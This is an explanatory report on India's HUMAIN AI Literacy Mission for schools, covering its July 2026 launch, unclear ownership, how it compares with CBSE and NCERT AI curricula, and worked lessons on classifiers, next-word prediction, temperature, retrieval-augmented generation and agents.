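# The HUMAIN AI Literacy Mission (HAILM) for schools in India

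## What was launched in July 2026 and who runs it

The HUMAIN AI Literacy Mission (HAILM) is a programme of lessons about artificial intelligence for pupils in Indian schools, from Class 3 (about age 8) to Class 12 (about 17), with training for their teachers and principals. It was launched at an event in New Delhi on 17 July 2026. The launch reports do not support describing it as a national government scheme, although some coverage credited it to "India". The Week (2026), an Indian news magazine with the fullest account of the event, attributed the launch to "education leaders". *Literacy mission launched to introduce structured AI education in schools* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI published by ThePrint, referred to "the organisation". Neither report names a ministry as the owner.

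Manit Jain, HAILM's Chief Visionary, and Amit Yadav, its chief executive, speak for the programme in these reports. HAILM offers schools AI lessons, live sessions, videos, classroom activities, ready-made teaching material, help with writing school policies, and a learning management system (software that delivers lessons and records pupils' progress). The organisers said that 750 schools had signed up by the launch. On 13 November 2026, Odisha Diary's *The Millennium Group of Schools Partners with Humain AI Literacy Mission (HAILM)* (2026) reported a partnership with a private school group in eight cities, which is the most recent news of the programme.

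### AI literacy

AI literacy means the knowledge and habits a person needs to understand AI systems, use them, and judge their output and effects. Definitions vary, and the one with the most institutional backing comes from a joint framework for primary and secondary schools by the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final version was published on 18 June 2026, a month before HAILM's launch. The framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, defines AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that enable learners to understand how AI systems work, evaluate their output, and use them ethically and creatively.

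Skill with the tools is therefore only part of AI literacy, as Sheridan (2026) states explicitly in *New AI Literacy Framework*. A pupil who can get a chatbot to write a passable essay has learned something useful. To count as AI literate, the pupil would also need to have some idea of how the chatbot produces text, check the essay for errors, and consider how handing over the work affects their own learning. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, adds that pupils should learn to decide when not to use AI at all. The full framework has nineteen competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

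Yadav told The Week that HAILM follows global frameworks, including those of the OECD, the European Union and the UN Development Programme. This is the organisers' own description, and The Week mentions no endorsement from any of those bodies. HAILM could have followed the OECD's framework, since a draft had been public since May 2025, although the final version was published only 29 days before the launch.

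### Indian school terms

A Class in India is a school year, or grade in American usage. Governments own and fund government schools, while private schools mostly rely on fees. A school board sets the syllabus and examinations for its affiliated schools, which can include both government and private ones. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) is a national board under the Ministry of Education. "ICSE" is the name of a Class 10 examination, but people also use it for the private national board that conducts the examination. The International Baccalaureate (IB) is an international programme found in India mainly in expensive private schools. Most Indian schools follow state boards.

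According to The Week, most of the schools in HAILM at its launch belonged to the CBSE, ICSE and IB boards. Yadav called the programme "board-agnostic", meaning a school can use it whatever syllabus it follows.

Indian reports use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so the organisers' target of "over 2 crore" pupils in three years means more than 20 million children.

### The launch at Bharat Mandapam

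The launch event took place on Friday 17 July at Bharat Mandapam, a state-owned convention centre in New Delhi. PTI's report, which was online that evening, gives this date, and The Week's report the next day also says the event was on Friday. India Education Diary's *HUMAIN AI Literacy Mission (HAILM) Brings Structured, Responsible AI Education to Schools* (2026) dates the launch to Monday 20 July, probably because the site put its own publication date on a press release.

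Ashish Sood, the education minister of Delhi, was the politician on the platform. He belongs to Delhi's own elected government, not the national cabinet. He said that classrooms had already made the "digital shift", and that pupils and teachers now needed to understand the AI systems around them, "safely and responsibly". He said an early start would help young people use technology with more confidence and better judgement. His remarks, as quoted by PTI, do not commit Delhi to paying for HAILM or using it in Delhi's government schools.

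Jain said that schools are eager to adopt AI but lack the time, worry about cheating, and have no structured way to do so. HAILM takes what he called a whole-school approach, in which school leaders get help with framing policies, teachers learn to guide pupils' use of AI, and pupils learn about AI itself. He wanted the basic course to be free so that access would not depend on money. He also warned that blind dependence on AI could dehumanise education, and said that adults could not leave children to work it out alone.

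Yadav told The Week that HAILM was "not a curriculum but a structured programme" and called it a value addition. PTI's report, however, lists "an AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 12" among the programme's contents. Both descriptions can be right if Yadav meant the official syllabus that a board prescribes, since a school can add extra lessons without waiting for its board to change anything. Yadav also said that HAILM was a pathway for schools to follow over time rather than a one-off intervention, and that engaging principals and teachers mattered more than engaging pupils alone.

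### Jain's McKinsey figure

The Week reports that, as part of his case for urgency, Jain cited the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, for the claim that the AI revolution is 10 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, with 300 times the scale and 3,000 times the impact. He then compared AI to a tsunami and said that children would have to learn to surf.

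The numbers are McKinsey's, but they are not about AI. They appear in *No Ordinary Disruption*, a book from May 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT was released. McKinsey Global Institute's *The four global forces breaking all the trends*, an edited extract from the book, applies them to four simultaneous changes: the growth of cities in emerging economies, the acceleration of technology, the ageing of populations, and increasing flows of trade, money, people and data between countries. The passage on technology covers smartphones, apps, messaging services and the mobile internet, and does not mention AI.

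The 3,000 is 10 multiplied by 300, and both numbers come from economic history. WorkingNation, an American outlet that covers jobs, quotes the comparison behind them. The United States took 53 years to double its output per person, starting with 10 million people. China did it in 12 years and India in 16, each with about 100 times as many people. The figure is therefore basically about how fast Asian economies grew and how many people the growth reached, and McKinsey used it as a rough gauge for all four changes together. Dobbs (2025), a former director of the institute who co-wrote the book, repeated the figure in the Indian magazine *Business Today* well after chatbots had become common, and still applied it to all four changes.

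The words "AI revolution" are The Week's paraphrase, so the mistake may be the reporter's rather than Jain's. Either way, the figure isn't evidence of how quickly AI is changing anything, though AI may well be moving faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

### The question of government ownership

People understandably took HAILM for a state scheme. Indian governments often call their own schemes "missions", and the national government's AI programme is named the IndiaAI Mission. HAILM's launch also featured a minister and took place in a state-owned hall. Rediff's *HUMAIN AI Literacy Mission To Revolutionise School Education* (2026) reprinted PTI's text under its own summary, which begins "India has launched", a claim PTI had not made.

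The organisers' announced plans look like those of an outside body that needs the agreement of schools and governments. PTI reported that "the organisation" would now concentrate on signing up schools, expanding teacher training and finding institutional partners, and that details of a state-by-state rollout would follow. According to The Week, it had also submitted proposals to the governments of Delhi and neighbouring Haryana, hoping to enter state-board schools. Sood was therefore speaking at the launch of a programme whose organisers had made a proposal to his own government. This is common for ministers and does not show that Delhi had agreed to anything. How the two governments replied is unknown.

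General web searches for HAILM by name find no government page about it and no website of its own. This does not prove that no public agency is involved, because such searches miss many official documents, and a direct search of the ministries' own sites might still find an agreement with one. The Week mentions that HAILM aligns with the National Education Policy of 2020, but a private programme can also follow a public policy. By comparison, the official AI module for Classes 9 to 12 is attributed to the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), the body that writes national textbooks, which released it on 23 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-On Learning* (2026).

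On present evidence HAILM is best described as a private initiative that has a state minister's goodwill and is looking for state customers.

### The people behind it

The launch reports do not describe Jain's career, but he is almost certainly the co-founder of the Heritage Schools, a group of private schools, whose name and field match his. According to *The Jains Go Out on the Balcony* (Hough, 2014), a profile in the magazine of Harvard's education school, Jain opened the first of three schools in 1999 with his father, a teacher trainer. The schools were fairly traditional at first. Jain and his colleagues later dropped uniforms and formal testing and organised the teaching around projects, against some resistance from parents and teachers who believed in rote learning. Jain wanted to show that progressive methods could work in schools of 2,000 pupils as well as in small ones, and in 2014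 he reckoned they were about halfway to that goal. He had just spent a year at Harvard on a master's degree in education.

Jain has also been chairman of FICCI ARISE, an association representing more than 1,300 schools, and helped start a postgraduate diploma for teachers, according to *Manit Jain*, a speaker biography from the ASU+GSV Summit, an American education conference. The positions it lists are matters of fact, though such biographies flatter their subjects. As far as these accounts show, his career has been in running schools and training teachers, not in AI. He would know many school heads through that work, which may have helped with the early sign-ups, but the organisers have not said how the first schools came to join.

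Much less is known about Yadav. One possible lead is Humain Learning, a business that sells online AI courses to school pupils. Its *Humain Champs* page advertises a ₹14,750 course that ran from 21 June to 18 July 2026, and lists Ragini Jain and an Amit Yadav as instructors. The six modules start with "The AI Revolution", go on to studying and creating with AI, and finish with how AI works, its ethics, and building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). The page shows seven courses and 30 students beside Yadav's name, so this looks like a small operation. A second version, *Humain Champs (Grade 8-12)*, costs the same, began on 4 July, and lists only Ragini Jain as instructor.

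Humain Learning is likely connected to HAILM, but this is an inference. Both use the odd spelling "Humain", involve someone named Amit Yadav, and teach AI to children of the same age, and Humain Learning's first course ended the day after HAILM's launch. However, neither course page mentions HAILM, and neither launch report mentions Humain Learning. Amit Yadav is a common name in India, but it would be quite a coincidence if two unrelated people with that name were both teaching AI to Indian schoolchildren under the label "Humain" in the same summer. Jain is also a common surname, so Ragini Jain's surname doesn't suggest that she is related to Manit Jain. A connection would be relevant to HAILM's purpose, because a free basic course in thousands of schools would also be good advertising for a paid one.

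Humain is also the name of a better-known organisation, Saudi Arabia's national AI company. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes the company as the flagship of the kingdom's AI infrastructure. It works in data centres, chips, energy and connectivity, with funding from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The launch reports mention no Saudi partner or investor, and nothing beyond the name suggests one.

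HAILM's legal form is unknown. Under Indian law it could be an ordinary company, a non-profit company, a trust or a registered society, and the form affects what it must disclose and whether anyone may take a profit from it. A search found no company registration, but that does not rule out any of the four. The organisers have not said who funds the work. This matters to schools because The Week describes the fees for HAILM's advanced courses as "subsidised" without saying who pays the subsidy.

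## The government's own AI curriculum and what alignment with NEP 2020 means

The Week's *How India's new AI literacy mission will reshape education* describes HAILM as aligned with India's National Education Policy of 2020 (NEP 2020). The policy has so little detail on teaching AI that almost any AI course for schools would fit it, and alignment does not mean that HAILM has official approval. CBSE schools also have an official AI curriculum to teach, which HAILM does not replace.

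### What NEP 2020 contains on AI

The Government of India's *National Education Policy 2020* (2020) covers AI and related skills in three paragraphs of its chapter on the school curriculum. Paragraph 4.23 includes "digital literacy, coding, and computational thinking" in a long list of things every pupil should learn, alongside vocational skills and ethical reasoning. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps and patterns that a person or a machine can follow. Paragraph 4.24 lists AI among the "contemporary subjects" that schools should introduce "at relevant stages", together with design thinking, organic living and holistic health. Under paragraph 4.25, mathematics and computational thinking will get more emphasis from the earliest years, partly through puzzles and games, and coding activities will begin in the Middle Stage (Classes 6 to 8).

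These paragraphs don't set an AI syllabus, a number of hours, a deadline or the Class in which AI lessons should start. Other bodies make those decisions. NCERT writes a national curriculum framework based on the policy, and the current one dates from 2023. State governments then prepare their own curricula, which "may be based on" NCERT's framework "to the extent possible". Paragraph 4.32 also calls NCERT's curriculum the "nationally acceptable criterion", so the national government clearly hoped that states would stay close to it, but the wording gives them a lot of freedom.

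States have this freedom because India's constitution puts education on the Concurrent List, the subjects on which both the national parliament and the states can make laws. *AI in Education* (2026), a background paper from the national government's press office (PIB), accordingly refers to the policy's "recommendations" and their influence on national and state education policies.

### Who decides that a programme is aligned

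In practice, the people who run a programme decide whether to call it aligned with NEP 2020. The policy's curriculum chapter has no procedure for checking a course against the policy and names no body to certify courses. A ministry or school board could review and endorse a private course, but The Week mentions no such review of HAILM.

The government's own programmes show that alignment with NEP 2020 is a loose standard. CBSE began offering AI as an optional subject in Class 9 in the 2019–20 school year, before the policy existed. In March 2026, PIB presented that subject, along with a 15-hour AI module from Class 6, as part of implementing the policy. Five weeks later, CBSE cited the same policy when it announced a quite different arrangement that starts in Class 3.

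CBSE's new curriculum also departs from the policy's text in places. Its goals for Classes 3 to 5 include familiarity with "block-based coding like Scratch", a visual programming language for children, but the policy introduces coding in Class 6. In a presentation to schools, CBSE cited paragraph 4.25 as the call to bring AI into school education. In that paragraph, the policy promises more mathematics and computational thinking. It mentions AI as a school subject in paragraph 4.24. The discrepancies are small, and nobody seems to regard them as breaches.

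HAILM's claim to align with NEP 2020 is therefore true, in that the policy calls for schools to introduce AI and HAILM helps them do it. But a principal can't tell from this claim whether the lessons are good or cover what the school's own board requires.

### The three parts of the official curriculum

The official curriculum consists of an optional CBSE subject in the upper Classes, a compulsory CBSE curriculum for Classes 3 to 8, and NCERT's new module for Classes 9 to 12. Most of the rules for the current school year (April 2026 to March 2027) come from the circular *Students' and Teachers' Resource books* (2026), which CBSE sent to schools in April.

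| Part | Classes | Hours | Assessment | Start | Compulsory in CBSE schools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a subject | 10 to 12 (Class 9 until 2025–26) | 210 a year in Classes 10 and 11 | 100 marks, half theory and half practical | 2019–20, in Class 9 | No |
| Computational thinking | 3 to 5 | 50 a year | Written puzzles, group activities, teachers' observations | 2026–27 | Yes, though the hours are flexible |
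| Computational thinking and AI | 6 to 8 | 100 a year, of which 20 are on AI | Tests, practical work, projects, discussions | 2026–27 | Yes, though the hours are flexible |
| NCERT module | 9 to 12 | 20 | Internal assessment by the school | Released 23 October 2026 | Apparently, under the April circular |

### AI as an optional subject

The optional subject is by far the most technical of the three. CBSE's *Artificial Intelligence (Sub. Code 417)*, the Class 10 version, devotes 160 of its 210 hours to AI and the rest to general job skills such as communication and self-management. Pupils learn how developers train and evaluate AI models, work with images and text, and write programs in Python. For the practical half of the marks, they submit at least 15 programs, take a practical exam, complete a project or similar work, and answer questions orally. CBSE recommends one computer for every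 two pupils, which many schools would struggle to provide.

The Class 11 version, CBSE's *Artificial Intelligence (Sub. Code 843)*, is just as long. It adds machine learning algorithms and a larger project, and gives nine hours to ethics. Five of its 100 marks are for a certificate from IBM's online training site or "any other industry certification", so private AI courses already have a small place in an official syllabus. It is unknown whether a HAILM certificate would qualify.

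Neither syllabus has a unit on large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The chatbots that Class 10 pupils try out include a recreation of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The subject covers the older foundations of AI thoroughly but offers much less on the tools pupils are likely to be using at home.

CBSE has ended its existing AI courses in Class 9 from 2026–27, while pupils already in Class 10 continue under the previous year's scheme. The Class 10 subject may well end the following year, when no pupils will come up from the Class 9 course, but CBSE did not announce this in the circular.

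### Computational thinking first, AI from Class 6

The curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 is the part that affects the most pupils. In the first version of its April circular, CBSE called it a "unified national curriculum". The board dropped those words from the revised version, which better reflects its powers, because the circular goes to CBSE schools and cannot bind those of other boards. In the revised version, CBSE also tells schools to download its resource books and use them in class.

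CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* includes no AI lessons before Class 6. The board's webinar slides for schools, *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe Classes 3 to 5 as "CT only — no AI yet". Pupils in these classes solve puzzles that follow the chapters of their mathematics textbook, and their usual teachers take the lessons.

In one puzzle from the slides, pupils use a grid of digits to find the largest four-digit number that takes only one digit from each row and column. The number should start with 9, and the grid has two 9s. Choosing the lower 9 blocks digits needed later, but the upper 9 leaves the 8 in the last row free, and the answer is 9852. Pupils have to think ahead about what each choice rules out, but they need no computer and learn nothing about AI as such.

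CBSE argues that starting this way will make AI easier to understand later, because a child who breaks up problems and spots patterns is practising the same kinds of reasoning that an AI system performs. The curriculum document supports this with a footnote to one journal article. The argument is plausible for some topics, such as how a program follows rules, but weaker for others, because skill at number puzzles does not obviously help a child see why a chatbot produces made-up facts. CBSE can still fairly say that the puzzles are good mathematics teaching.

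The drawback of the delay is that pupils already use AI. According to the same slides, they use voice assistants and YouTube recommendations, and using generative tools for homework is "increasingly common", but they have very little awareness of how AI works. Under the official plan, a nine-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with homework will wait about two years for a first lesson on what a chatbot is.

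From Class 6, pupils get 100 hours a year: 40 on computational thinking, 20 on AI and 40 on two projects that combine several subjects. The AI lessons start with simple comparisons. The Class 6 handbook, for example, explains labelled data with a pile of notebooks. The teacher knows whose each one is if it has a name on it, but otherwise has to work it out from the handwriting, much as a program has to find groups in unlabelled data. Class 7 covers how computers handle images and language, and how AI can be biased. A typical project that year is a weekly food planner based on data about nutrition and daily routines. In Class 8, pupils try simple AI tools that need no programming and look for bias in datasets.

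CBSE describes the hours as suggested, so schools can adjust them, but they can't skip the content. The school education secretary, Sanjay Kumar, said in May that the curriculum had been rolled out and that teaching would begin after the summer holidays, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). In Delhi those holidays usually end around the start of July, so the official lessons were due to begin only weeks before HAILM's launch. The number of schools that started on time is unknown.

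### The NCERT module for Classes 9 to 12

NCERT wrote its 20-hour module with faculty from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Madras and Jodhpur. Two of the ten members of CBSE's expert committee for the younger classes were also from IIT Madras. The module assumes no prior knowledge of AI, which makes sense this year because pupils now in Class 9 or above were too old for the new curriculum when it began.

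Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026) lists five units, which start with the AI pupils meet every day and how programs learn from examples, then cover AI's mistakes, privacy and responsible behaviour, and end with current AI tools. The module has much more about living with AI, and less about building it, than the optional subject. Mehta's *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026) reports that pupils learn a five-step method for checking information, read the privacy policies of apps they use, and are warned never to give an AI tool their passwords or identity numbers.

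The main activity in the second unit illustrates the approach. Pupils train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to recognise everyday objects, and then try to make it fail. A class that chose cups and bottles, for example, would take and label a few dozen photographs of each. The software then adjusts itself until it can tell the two sets apart, after which it will usually label a new photograph of a cup correctly.

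Next the pupils look for the program's weak points. If all the cups in the training photographs were white and stood on a desk, the program may have learned to rely on the colour or the desk as much as on the shape. It might then label a steel tumbler on the floor as a bottle. The pupils can add pictures of steel tumblers, train the program again and see whether it improves. The experiment shows them that the program depends on the quality and variety of its examples, which they could easily memorise from a textbook without really believing it.

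According to The New Indian Express's *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026), schools can run the activities with or without digital devices. Many more schools can therefore use the module, but this exercise would lose much of its value on paper because pupils couldn't try to make a real program fail.

It is less clear whether schools have to teach the module. Rediff's *NCERT Launches New AI & CT Module For High School Students* (2026), another reprint of a PTI story, says Classes 9 to 12 "will now study" it, while Hindustan Times calls it a "foundational learning resource", which sounds more optional. The best evidence that they do is CBSE's April circular, under which schools were to teach NCERT's modules in 2026–27 as part of internal assessment (marks awarded by the school itself). The module is therefore probably compulsory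 in CBSE schools but not in schools under other boards.

The release also came late in the school year. CBSE schools had about five months left to fit in 20 hours, and less for Classes 10 and 12, whose board examinations usually begin in February. Kumar had said in May that NCERT was writing AI textbooks for Classes 9 to 12, so the module may be a stopgap.

### What HAILM adds for a CBSE school

Yadav describes HAILM as "not a curriculum but a structured programme", so a CBSE school that adopts it must still meet the board's requirements.

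The youngest pupils have the most to gain from HAILM, because CBSE has no AI lessons for Classes 3 to 5. HAILM's pathway for those classes includes teaching children that an AI character is not a human being. The two curricula overlap only slightly, mostly in block-based coding, and a school that adopts HAILM would still have to teach CBSE's computational thinking puzzles.

In Classes 6 to 8 the overlap is much larger, especially on ethics. The new CBSE curriculum's AI syllabus for these three Classes has twelve units of five hours each, and four of them, a third of the AI teaching time, are about ethics, fairness or safe use. Yadav gave The Week a similar share for HAILM, saying that 30 to 40 per cent of its content is about values, ethics and responsible AI. He also said these topics were "largely missing from mainstream education". That isn't true of the new CBSE curriculum, but he may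 have had older syllabuses in mind, or the many schools outside CBSE.

HAILM's stronger selling point for these Classes is probably its newer material. None of CBSE's twelve units is specifically about generative AI, although chatbots come up as an example. A school might use HAILM's lessons to supplement the 20 hours on AI, since CBSE lets schools choose their own platform for projects and assignments. The lessons could not sensibly replace those hours, because schools are instructed to use CBSE's resource books. The school would also still need to teach the computational thinking and run the two projects.

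For Classes 9 to 12, HAILM moves on to LLMs and AI agents. This could suit pupils who want more than the NCERT module offers but don't want a 210-hour examined subject. Some duplication is likely because both cover the responsible use of AI tools. HAILM's lessons would not earn a pupil marks in the optional AI subject, except possibly the few marks given for an industry certificate.

The main problem with the overlap is time. Jain himself named lack of time as one of the things holding schools back, and CBSE has just given them 50 to 100 hours a year of new material, although it has fitted much of this into existing lessons. The Week gives no number of hours for HAILM. A school considering it should ask how many hours it takes and compare its lessons with the CBSE handbooks, which are free to download.

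### Schools of other boards

HAILM could make a bigger difference in a school outside CBSE. The April circular does not apply there, so the school has to meet only its own board's requirements, which vary. HAILM is independent of the boards, so it might give pupils their first organised lessons on AI where their board requires little or nothing on the subject.

Such a school could instead borrow CBSE's handbooks or NCERT's module. The national government also runs SOAR, which has three 15-hour AI modules for pupils in Classes 6 to 12, and YUVA AI for All, a free introductory course of about four hours. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes the YUVA course as available in 11 languages. HAILM's free basic course is therefore one of several low-cost choices, and its advantage would have to come from its lessons or the help it gives teachers.

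Most government schools in Delhi are affiliated with CBSE, although The Week presents HAILM's proposals to the Delhi and Haryana governments as a way into state-board schools. CBSE sent its April circular to Delhi's Director of Education to pass on to schools. If Delhi accepted HAILM's proposal, it would mostly be adding a programme to schools that already have to teach the official curriculum. HAILM would add more in Haryana, which has its own state board and whose education department is not among those to which CBSE sent the circular.

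## What pupils are taught from Class 3 to Class 12

HAILM's organisers have told the public very little about its lessons. The most detailed description is a single sentence in The Week, which divides the programme into three pathways, for Classes 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 12. The technologies it lists range from Scratch and Blockly, two programming tools for beginners, to AI agents. In between are LLMs, the wider field of natural language processing, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

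The sentence doesn't match the technologies to the pathways. The list runs roughly from easy to hard, so the youngest pupils probably learn Scratch and the oldest learn about agents, but this is a guess, and the items in between could belong to almost any pathway. The list also doesn't show whether the youngest children learn about AI or only about coding, because Scratch can be used to teach both. For example, AI Singapore's *AI for Kids (AI4K)*, a course for children aged 9 to 12, teaches how programs learn from labelled examples and how computers handle images and language, which the children then apply by building a simple application in Scratch.

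HAILM's organisers do not appear to have published a syllabus, and about a dozen web searches found none. PTI's launch report in ThePrint lists the lesson formats but names no technologies. Odisha Diary describes the courses for the Millennium schools as "self-paced", so pupils there will presumably do at least part of the work on their own. The number and titles of the lessons are unknown, as is what a pupil should be able to do at the end of each pathway.

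Other programmes do publish this kind of detail. The *AI literacy topic list* from Central Square Foundation, an Indian education non-profit, includes subtopics such as data literacy and neural networks, and separates what teachers learn from what they share with pupils. A school could reasonably ask HAILM for a similar list before signing up.

How HAILM explains its technologies is therefore unknown. But the technologies are well documented, and a decent lesson on any of them would have to cover roughly the following points.

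### Block programs and learned rules

In Scratch, which comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), children build programs by snapping coloured blocks together on the screen instead of typing code, which avoids spelling mistakes. Blockly, which Google developed, is a toolkit for making block editors like this, and the current version of Scratch uses it.

A block program that sorts limes from mangoes by weight might look like this, with each line standing for a block:

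```
when green flag clicked
ask "How many grams does it weigh?" and wait
if answer > 150 then
    say "mango"
else
    say "lime"
```

The pupil who wrote the program chose the number 150, and the program applies it to every fruit, so it labels a small mango weighing 110 grams as a lime. It will keep making that mistake until somebody changes the number.

A classifier finds the rule from examples instead, as the image program in NCERT's module does with photographs. With fruit, the arithmetic can be done by hand. Suppose the class weighs three limes (40, 55 and 70 grams) and three mangoes (110, 180 and 250 grams) and labels each one. The learning program tries a cut-off halfway between each pair of neighbouring weights and counts how many of the six fruits each cut-off would misclassify.

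| Cut-off | Mistakes | Fruits on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5 g | 2 | Limes of 55 g and 70 g |
| 62.5 g | 1 | Lime of 70 g |
| 90 g | 0 | None |
| 145 g | 1 | Mango of 110 g |
| 215 g | 2 | Mangoes of 110 g and 180 g |

The program keeps 90 grams as the cut-off because it sorts all the class's fruit correctly, so a new fruit of 100 grams will be labelled a mango. Nobody typed in the number 90, and the cut-off can change if the class adds more fruit, without anyone rewriting the program.

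The same example shows how bad data causes errors. Suppose a pupil accidentally labels the 180-gram mango "lime". The cut-offs at 90 and 215 grams now each make one mistake, so the program has no basis for choosing 90, the right one. If it uses 215, it will classify a 200-gram mango as a lime. Practical classifiers adjust thousands or millions of numbers and use many more features than weight, but wrong or one-sided examples cause similar errors in them.

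### Language processing and next-word prediction

Natural language processing means getting computers to handle human language, as in translation, speech recognition and spam filtering. A simple version works like the fruit classifier, with words in place of weights. Given a few hundred film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, a program can count the words and learn that "boring" appears mostly in the negative ones. It will probably misjudge a review that says "not boring at all", because counting words ignores their order.

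LLMs handle such sentences much better because they process each word together with the words around it. During training, an LLM receives huge amounts of text with the next word hidden. It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next more likely. This resembles the fruit lesson, except that nobody has to label the examples, because the correct answer is already in the text.

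Teaching materials often start by introducing LLMs as predictors of text. AUC Woodruff Library's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course Summary* (2026), the outline of an American university library's course, does this in its first lesson. In *A practical AI literacy guide for parents*, Weeks suggests playing "guess the next word" with young children, which needs no computer. A whole class could play by voting on the next word, and each word's share of the votes would be its probability.

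For the unfinished sentence "The monsoon usually reaches Kerala in", a model might give "June" a probability of 60 per cent, "May" 30 per cent and "December" 10 per cent. These numbers are made up, and a real model would spread its probabilities over tens of thousands of options. The software picks one of the words at random according to those odds and adds it to the sentence. It then runs the model again on the longer sentence to get the next word, and so on until the answer is complete.

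The monsoon normally arrives in Kerala around 1 June, so the answer is right or nearly right nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the answer is December, which is wrong. Both sentences are equally fluent and the model produced them in the same way, so a pupil can't tell from the wording which is false. People call such made-up output a hallucination.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Their total is 0.46, so the new probability of "June" is 0.36 divided by 0.46, or about 78 per cent.

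| Temperature | June | May | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

A low temperature makes the output more predictable, but not necessarily more truthful. If the model had wrongly given December a probability of 60 per cent, lowering the temperature would have made that error more common.

Current chatbots would get the monsoon question right almost every time, partly because the fact appears so often in their training data and partly because many of them can search the web. Pupils who learned only that "it only guesses the next word" would therefore underrate them. Some models write working software by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so knowing that a model works by prediction is a poor guide to how hard a task it can manage.

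### Retrieval-augmented generation

An LLM's training data ends at some date and normally leaves out private documents, such as a school's handbook. RAG gets round this by looking up relevant text at the moment of the question. Suppose a school wants a chatbot that can answer questions about its 60-page handbook. The steps are:

1. The software splits the handbook into passages, perhaps a paragraph each. It turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
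2. A pupil asks, "Can I bring my phone to school?" The software turns the question into an embedding too, and finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to it.
3. The software adds those passages to the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The LLM writes an answer, ideally with a reference to the passage it came from.

Many of the failures happen before the LLM starts writing. For example, one paragraph of the handbook might ban mobile phones, and the next might begin, "The class teacher may make exceptions to the above." The second paragraph doesn't mention phones, so its embedding may be quite far from the question's. The search then finds the ban but misses the exception. The chatbot answers "No" and cites a real paragraph, which makes the incomplete answer look well supported. Splitting the handbook into overlapping passages would often fix this problem.

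RAG also works badly for questions about the whole document, such as how many rules involve parents, because it retrieves only a few passages. If the school has loaded both last year's handbook and this year's, the search may find the old rule. The LLM can also misread a passage or, when no passage contains the answer, give a plausible one from its training. A good classroom habit would be to open the passage behind an answer and read the paragraphs on either side.

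### Agents

An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop and is connected to tools such as a web browser, calendar or email account. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool, checks the result against the goal, and then stops or plans the next step.

For example, a teacher might ask an agent to find a February date for a museum trip and draft a note to parents. The agent plans to check the examination timetable first. It opens the timetable, finds exams until the 12th, and rules out the first half of the month. Next it checks the museum's website, sees that the museum is closed on Mondays, and picks Tuesday the 16th. It writes the note, checks that the note has the right date, and stops. If the website had been down, the agent could have changed its plan and looked for the opening days elsewhere. In the fruit program, by contrast, the pupil set every step in advance.

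Checking matters because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes a ten-step task correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). If it checks its work and repairs half of the errors, the success rate rises to 97.5 per cent per step and about 78 per cent for the whole task. The best current agents are far more reliable than this on many tasks, but their errors still add up, so pupils have a reason to read an agent's work before anyone acts on it.

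### The Humain Champs module list

Humain Learning, a similarly named business whose link to HAILM is likely but unconfirmed, has published much more about its teaching than HAILM has. The modules and materials below come from its page for the summer 2026 Humain Champs course for older pupils, and are not HAILM's syllabus.

| Module | Some of the materials |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI Revolution | Guidebooks to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity; AI's environmental impact; the future of jobs |
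| 2. Learning Better with AI | Study strategies; prompts; how children learn; "Cognitive Decay" |
| 3. Studying Smarter with AI | Guidebook to NotebookLM; a verification method; making question banks; Model Context Protocol |
| 4. Creating with AI | Guide to the video tool Runway; making images; storytelling; AI in journalism |
| 5. Learning how AI works and its ethics | Tokens; vectors and embeddings; temperature; hallucinations; types of bias |
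| 6. Building AI Agents | Tutorial on n8n; UNESCO on the ethics of AI; guardrails |

The course teaches pupils to use AI first and explains how it works in the fifth module, after guidebooks to at least five products. This order probably holds teenagers' attention better than starting with embeddings would. But pupils rely on chatbots for four modules before the main lesson on why chatbots make things up, although the verification method in the third module should help.

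Bias, in the fifth module, means a systematic error that favours or harms some groups or cases, often because the training examples were one-sided.

The sixth module uses n8n, a tool for building automations by linking boxes on a screen. A pupil could use it to make a fixed sequence, such as emailing the teacher whenever somebody fills in a form. This is closer to a Scratch program than to an agent. To make an agent, the pupil would add an LLM that chooses which tool to use next. The n8n video lasts 5 minutes and 50 seconds, so it can only be an introduction. The third module includes Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, which is fairly advanced for schoolchildren.

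These titles show which topics are covered but not how deeply. Most of the materials on how AI works are links to other people's articles and videos, and the main teaching is presumably in the presentations, which only paying pupils can open. A few titles are odd choices, such as "The First Person to Live to 1000 Has Already Been Born" and "Return of the Dire Wolf", which sound like biology rather than AI. The first also states a wild speculation as fact, though it would make a good exercise in checking claims if teachers use it that way.

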